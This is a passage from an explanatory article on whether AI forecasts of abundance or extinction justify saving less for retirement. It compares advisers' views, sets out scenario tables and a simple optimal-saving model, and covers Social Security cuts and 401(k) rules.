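She could make it up by saving nearly $20,000 a year instead of $10,000 from age 50 to 67, but only if she kept a job that paid enough. If AI had cut her wages by then, she couldn't do it. The argument therefore applies best to a future in which AI is good enough to take her job but abundance hasn't reached her, because otherwise she wouldn't need the money.

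Even a person who agrees with Musk can gain from an employer's 401(k) contribution. Suppose a worker earning $60,000 puts in 6 percent of her pay, or $3,600, and her employer adds 50 cents for each dollar, bringing the total to $5,400. If she later withdrew it all early, paying a 10 percent penalty and 12 percent income tax, she would keep about $4,210. If she had instead taken the $3,600 as wages and paid the same income tax rate, she would have kept about $3,170.

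She comes out a third ahead even without investment growth, if she has worked there long enough to keep the employer's money and the plan lets her withdraw it. She often has to leave the job first. Of the reasons advisers give for saving, this one depends least on what happens with AI, because money only has to stay useful until she can withdraw it.

### Advisers who expect abundance

Value Research's columnist agrees with Musk that machines will do most unpleasant work and that things will become very cheap. But if machines do the work, the columnist argues, people will earn less from jobs, and the main way to share in the abundance will be to own part of what produces it. He recommends buying shares, either directly or through monthly payments into a mutual fund. Anderson made a shorter version of this argument in January, saying that Musk's own fortune shows why people should own assets.

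This argument answers the conditional claim better than warnings about bad forecasts do, because it starts from Musk's premise about robots and reaches the opposite conclusion. But it depends on the columnist's assumption that abundance reaches owners first and someone who only earned a salary last, "if it reaches him at all". If everyone received plenty within a year or two, owning shares would give a saver only a short head start.

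Shares may also be a poor way to own the gains because, as Varghese points out, competition could pass those gains on to shoppers. Kelly told Hannon that AI-driven abundance would make assets in limited supply, such as property, more valuable. Value Research's columnist also takes abundance seriously but favours owning the machines. Someone with both a broad stock fund and a house doesn't have to choose between these views.

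The columnist adds that saving paid for the factories and medicines people now take for granted, and that a future of plenty will come from saving too. That is true of a whole country, but it doesn't give any one household a reason to save, because one family's $5,000 a year won't change when abundance arrives.

Schrager calls herself an AI optimist and says she has invested in AI through an index fund, which holds shares across the whole market. She expects financial bubbles and disruption but thinks AI will leave people better off. She writes that people will still need to save for retirement even in the best possible future. That is plausible for a very rich country that still uses money, but it would be false if nobody needed to pay for food, housing or care, as Musk claims in his boldest predictions.

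Schrager agrees with Musk in one case, writing that nobody would need to save if AI killed everyone, but she thinks that possibility is too unlikely to dictate anyone's retirement strategy. Esposito (2026) reports in *A former Google engineer is so sure AI will destroy humanity* that Nate Soares stopped saving because of it.

Krueger makes a smaller concession to Musk, that AI and automation are already lowering some costs, but she won't base her own saving on it. If she believed him, she asks, why not empty her 401(k) and spend it all now? Her argument counts against the claim that saving is pointless, but not against contributing a little less.

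Varghese comes closest to saying when saving less would be sensible. He writes that it could make sense if the price of a home, or of the care a person expects to need, falls and stays down, or if she gains a reliable new income. Until she can put a number on one of those changes, he sees good reason for her to keep saving what she can.

His test uses the bills a particular retiree will face. Cheaper phone plans and software would hardly count, and cheaper construction would count only if it lowered the rent where she wants to live. But the test requires proof before any change, and a 35-year-old won't know the price of care in 2060 until most of her working life is over. She may save too much while waiting for certainty, but if she saves less because of a forecast, she may find out too late that it was wrong.

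## How much to save when the forecast may be wrong

A worker has to decide how much to save long before she can know what AI will do. The table gives the cost of saving and of not saving in four possible futures, for someone who could put aside $6,000 a year for 25 years.

| Future | Cost of saving | Cost of not saving |
|---|---|---|
| Shared abundance | Up to $150,000 of earlier spending, for little or no benefit | None |
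| Ordinary growth | The same $150,000, which she gets back with a return | About $11,500 a year less to live on in old age |
| AI wealth that is not shared | The same, and harder to spare if her wages are falling | Perhaps everything beyond a public pension, with no wages to make up the loss |
| Human extinction | Whatever spending she gave up before the end | None |

Saving is a mistake in two of the four futures, but not saving is a bigger mistake in the other two. A person with a salary can usually spare $6,000 more easily than a pensioner can do without $11,500. The saver would also stop once abundance arrived. If that happened in 2036, she would have given up $60,000 of spending rather than the full $150,000.

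"Ordinary growth" covers some bad outcomes too. Schrager describes one in which AI is useful but raises productivity slowly, the data centres don't pay off, and the stock market falls and takes years to recover. The government would collect less tax while still owing its debts and pensions. A saver's shares would lose value just as the government had more trouble paying her Social Security.

### Retirement with and without the savings

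At a real return of 5 percent, the worker's first $6,000 more than triples by the time she retires, and her last $6,000 hardly grows. She ends up with about $286,000. Withdrawing 4 percent of that a year gives her about $11,500, or $950 a month.

The average retired worker will receive about $2,170 a month from Social Security in 2027, according to *Former Google Engineer Says He Stopped Saving For Retirement* (Tiarsmith, 2026). The second column of the next table applies the 22 percent cut that the programme's trustees project for late 2032 if Congress does nothing.

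| Yearly income | Full benefit | Benefit after a 22 percent cut |
|---|---|---|
| Without the savings | $26,000 | $20,300 |
| With the savings | $37,500 | $31,800 |

The saver is better off after the cut than the non-saver is without it. Even if her fund lost 40 percent in a bad market, she would have about $27,200 a year, still barely more than the non-saver has without the cut.

The 5 percent return is reasonable for a fund mostly in shares, but nobody guarantees it. At 3 percent, roughly what inflation-linked government bonds paid in December 2026, she would have $219,000 and could draw about $8,750 a year. The benefit figures are also simplified. Social Security bases a new retiree's benefit on wages, which usually rise, so someone retiring in 2051 would probably be due more than $26,000 in today's money. But by then Social Security could be paying less than 78 percent of what it owed.

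Abundance that arrived after she retired would reduce how much she needs to save. If she knew it would arrive exactly ten years into her retirement, she could spend her fund down to zero over those ten years, and $88,000 would give her $11,500 a year. She could reach that amount by saving about $1,850 a year instead of $6,000. But if abundance came five years later than she expected, she would have to live on only Social Security for those five years.

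### How sure she would have to be

A simple model shows how confident a person must be that abundance is coming before she stops saving entirely. It divides her life into two periods of equal length. She earns 60 (say, in thousands of dollars a year) in the first and receives a pension of 20 in the second. Her savings double between the two periods. With probability p, abundance arrives and makes her savings worthless. Otherwise she lives on her pension and savings.

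If she saves an amount s, she spends 60 − s while working and 20 + 2s in an ordinary old age. The benefit of one more dollar shrinks as spending rises, and γ (gamma), the same number as in the Ramsey rule, sets how fast. Halving her spending doubles the benefit of her next dollar when γ is 1 and multiplies it by eight when γ is 3, so with the higher γ she is much more afraid of being poor.

Saving one more dollar costs her the benefit of that dollar today, which is (60 − s)^(−γ). In return she gets two dollars in old age, each worth (20 + 2s)^(−γ), but they are useful only with probability 1 − p. She should keep saving until the cost and the expected benefit are equal:

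(60 − s)^(−γ) = 2(1 − p)(20 + 2s)^(−γ)

Rearranging gives

(20 + 2s) / (60 − s) = (2(1 − p))^(1/γ)

The left side is her spending in an ordinary old age divided by her spending now. At p = 0.5 the right side is 1, because the doubling of her money offsets the 50% chance that it will be useless. She therefore saves 13.3 now, so that she can spend 46.7 in each period.

| Chance that savings become worthless | Best saving, γ = 3 | Best saving, γ = 1 |
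|---|---|---|
| 0% | 17 | 25 |
| 25% | 15 | 20 |
| 50% | 13 | 13 |
| 75% | 10 | 4 |
| 90% | 6 | 0 |
| 95% | 3 | 0 |
| Saving reaches zero above | 98% | 83% |

The threshold in the last row comes from setting s to zero. The left side is then 20/60, or one third, so saving stops when 2(1 − p) falls to (1/3)^γ. With γ at 3, that happens when p is about 98 percent. Economists commonly use values of γ from 0.5 to 5, which give thresholds from 71 percent to 99.8 percent.

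In May 2024, Musk put the chance of abundance at 80 percent. If she adopted that number and γ were 3, she would save 9, about half of what she would save if she ignored AI. If she instead gave abundance a 10 percent chance, the most that bond yields could support, she would save 16. Musk's forecast can therefore justify a large cut in saving for someone who mostly believes it. She could call saving pointless only if she were nearly certain of abundance or not very afraid of being poor.

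*How much money should we be saving for retirement?* (Denkenberger 2025), an unpolished forum draft, offers a simpler rule. A person estimates the chance that transformative AI will *not* have arrived by the time she retires, and saves that percentage of what she would normally save. If that chance is 50%, she saves half the normal amount. The model gives a fairly similar answer if γ is 1, but more than three quarters of the normal amount if γ is 3. The rule doesn't account for the fact that each cut in saving would leave her poorer in a retirement without transformative AI, which makes the next dollar of savings more valuable.

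### What the model leaves out

The amounts in the table are not recommended savings rates. Saving 17 out of 60 is 28 percent of income, and the share is this high because the model assumes that retirement lasts as long as work. The threshold doesn't depend on the lengths of the two periods, so it is more reliable than the amounts.

The model also assumes an ordinary old age is predictable. She doesn't know what her investments will earn, how long she will live or whether she will need years of care, and each of these uncertainties is a reason to save more. The model also leaves out impatience, which is a reason to save less. She may also need the money before she retires. Varghese gives the example of a worker who lives on part of a lump sum from an old employer while looking for a job, and advises counting only the money that will be left for later life.

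The worker in the model decides once, but real people can change their minds as evidence comes in. *Strategic Wealth Accumulation*, the model in which households compete to build up wealth, treats time more realistically because its households save year by year without knowing when AI will arrive. *Optimal Savings under Transition Uncertainty and Learning Dynamics* (2026) studies households that don't know how likely the economy is to switch states and that learn from what they see. Its results are not specific to AI. Uncertainty makes those households save more at first, and the wealth they build up helps them keep their spending steady later. By that reasoning, being unsure whether the economy is about to change is a reason to save.

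### If the wealth is not shared

The biggest omission is the third future in the first table, where AI produces enormous wealth but she gets little of it. Suppose γ is 3 and she gives shared abundance a 50 percent chance, ordinary growth 25 percent and unshared wealth 25 percent. If her pension were half as large in the unshared future and her savings still doubled, she would save 15 instead of 13.

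If her pension disappeared altogether in that future, she would save 18, more than the 17 she would save with no AI, even though she still thinks there is an even chance that she will never need the money. She would stop saving only if she were certain of never needing it, because stopping would otherwise risk leaving her with nothing.

Higher returns don't necessarily mean she should save more. If her pension halved but her savings quadrupled, the answer would go back to about 13, because each dollar she saved would be worth much more. So the risk to her pension and wages is a stronger reason to save than the hope of very high returns.

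Savings would protect her only partly. In *Hedging the Singularity* (2026), AI can shrink ordinary households' share of total consumption while the total grows. If a group consumed 60 percent of an output of 100, and output tripled while the group's share fell to 15 percent, its consumption would drop from 60 to 45. Households in the model can buy stock in listed AI companies, but some AI companies are private, and nobody can buy insurance on future wages. A 401(k) would make someone in her position less poor, though it might not make up for a lost career.

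### Stopping because of extinction

VnExpress reported Musk's view alongside that of Nate Soares, who stopped saving for retirement because he expects AI to kill everyone. Their opposite forecasts have the same effect in the model, because savings are worthless to people who can have anything they want or who are dead. So p is the chance that either forecast comes true.

Someone who partly believes both men therefore has to add the probabilities of the two outcomes they predict. If she thinks abundance and extinction each have a 30 percent chance, p is 60 percent, and with γ at 3 she would save about 12. She could reasonably cut her saving by more than a quarter without thinking that either outcome is likely.

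Soares's own estimate of the danger is more than 50 percent within ten years, as Gioino (2026) reports in *Ex–Google engineer Nate Soares hasn’t added to his 401(k) in a decade*. An even chance would justify saving 13 instead of 17. But most workers are more than ten years from retirement. If the danger continued at the same yearly rate, the chance of surviving three decades would be one in eight. It would then be best to save 7 if γ is 3, and nothing if γ is 1. On his own numbers, Soares's choice not to add to his 401(k) is closer to reasonable than it first looks.

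Soares's decision not to save for retirement is harder to justify given his other remarks. He said that he doesn't think extinction is inevitable and that he does everything he can to stop it. If he succeeds, and governments prevent anyone from building a superintelligence, he will grow old in a fairly ordinary economy and need a pension. He does still hold the 401(k) from his years at Google, so he would have some savings.

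Tiarsmith accepts that Soares's reasoning is coherent but disputes its premise, quoting Futurism's point that there is no consensus that such a future is possible. That lack of consensus doesn't require Soares to ignore his own estimate, but it is a good reason for other people not to adopt it. Tiarsmith also calculates that someone earning $80,000 who copied Soares could lose employer contributions that might grow to roughly $50,000 over a decade.

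The same objection came up when Annapurna (2026) asked readers of the forum LessWrong, many of whom expect superintelligence soon, *Has anyone here stopped saving for retirement?* Only two people had answered, and neither had stopped. Ustice wrote that a person who sees an 80 percent chance of being dead in two years still needs a plan for the other 20 percent, in which she would have her whole life ahead of her. StanislavKrym argued that fear of a permanent underclass is no reason to save less.

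StanislavKrym also questioned rushing through a list of life's ambitions before superintelligence arrives, which makes sense only if superintelligence will take the opportunity away. A person who expects extinction has a reason to see Japan now, while someone who expects abundance gains less by spending her savings on the trip today, because she could go later for almost nothing. A person who fears the extinction Soares forecasts can also spend the money on trying to prevent it.

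Some people who fear AI keep saving but avoid retirement accounts. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, told Marketplace (2023) that he was not putting money into his 401(k) because he wanted access to it in a catastrophe, such as a war fought with AI. Because he still saves the money elsewhere, he is much better protected than someone who spends it.

### Who could reasonably save less

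People who already have a secure income for old age need much less confidence in the forecast to stop saving. In the model, the confidence they need depends on the size of their pension relative to their present income.

| Secure income in old age, if present income is 60 | Stop saving above, γ = 3 | Stop saving above, γ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 98% | 83% |
| 40 | 85% | 67% |
| 60 | 50% | 50% |

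A couple with two good pensions and a paid-off house might be in the bottom row. They could stop adding to their investments if they thought AI was slightly more likely than not to make the money useless. Existing wealth has much the same effect as a pension.

Money that a 75-year-old puts aside now has little time to grow, and she knows far more about her future rent, health and pension than a 30-year-old does. If she thinks abundance is likely by the time she is 90, she could spend a little faster. Drawing 5 percent of $286,000 instead of 4 percent would give her about $2,900 more a year. But she can't easily go back to work if the forecast is wrong, so she would be wise to keep some money for care.

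For people who are short of money now, the AI forecast has little effect on how much to save. A worker who earns 25 and expects a pension of 20 would save only about 3.5 in the model even if p were zero, because she is nearly as poor today as she will be in retirement. A credit card balance of $5,000 at 20 percent interest costs $1,000 a year, and paying it off is a better investment than almost any fund. Many Americans have little or nothing saved for retirement, according to surveys cited by Fortune (2026). Some of them could save more, but a parent who pays for a child's dental care instead of contributing to a pension is not making a mistake.

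A healthy 35-year-old with a decent salary and no savings has the weakest case for not saving, because she has the most to gain from growth and decades in which things could go wrong.

### Choices that are hard to reverse

Saving now and stopping later is easier than starting late and catching up. Suppose one worker saves $6,000 a year for ten years and then stops, while another saves nothing for ten years and then saves $6,000 a year for fifteen. At a 5 percent real return, the first has $157,000 after 25 years and the second has $129,000, even though the first paid in $60,000 and the second $90,000.

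The first ten years end in 2036, when, according to Musk, money won't matter. If he is right, the early saver can stop, having given up $60,000 of spending. If he is wrong, she keeps saving and reaches $286,000. The late saver, starting with nothing, would have to save about $13,300 a year to reach the same amount.

She can't recover some of what she loses by waiting. An employer won't go back and match contributions she didn't make, and the law limits how much she can add to a 401(k) each year, so she can't make up ten missed years at once. Leaving a career early is harder still to undo, because her skills go out of date. So is taking on a large debt because she expects money to stop mattering soon, since lenders would still expect payment if it didn't.

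Money in a retirement account is easier to get back than many people assume. *Retirement Accounts and Short Timelines* (2024) answers people who avoid these accounts because they expect utopia or extinction. It recommends comparing an ordinary investment account with a Roth 401(k), in which the worker pays income tax before the money goes in and usually none on the growth. She can move the account into a Roth IRA, a similar account that she holds herself, and then withdraw what she paid in without tax or penalty. She also has ways to withdraw some of the growth early.

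The account has other advantages in a bad future. It protects up to about $1.5 million of savings from creditors in a bankruptcy, and officials usually ignore retirement accounts when deciding who is poor enough for public help. Someone who loses a job to AI might value both protections. The main obstacle is that some employers don't allow transfers until the worker leaves. Money needed for a house deposit in the next few years is better kept elsewhere.

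A nervous saver who wants access to her money can therefore put enough in the 401(k) to get the employer's full match and keep the rest where she can reach it immediately.

### Signs that would justify a change

The 4 percent rule gives a rough way to adjust a savings target when expected expenses change. A retiree needs about 25 times what she must withdraw each year, so if she expects her yearly bills to fall permanently by $1,000, her target drops by $25,000. If home-care robots became good enough to save her $3,000 a year, she could aim for $75,000 less. A dependable public payment of $11,500 a year, rising with prices, would replace the whole $286,000.

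Neither a promise on X nor a single round of cheques is enough to call the payments dependable. A law that set the amount and included a tax to pay for it would be a reason to save somewhat less. Several years of payments that had continued through a change of government would be a much better reason. She would also want to know that the payments went to retired people as well as workers who had lost their jobs.

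The best price evidence would be a fall in rents where she plans to live and in the hourly cost of help with washing and dressing. The fall would have to last several years, because a temporary glut could lower prices for one year.

More capable AI models, soaring technology shares and factories full of robots would make both shared abundance and unshared wealth more likely, so she couldn't decide from them alone whether to save more or less. If pay in her line of work started falling and Congress did nothing, she would have a reason to save more while she still had a wage.
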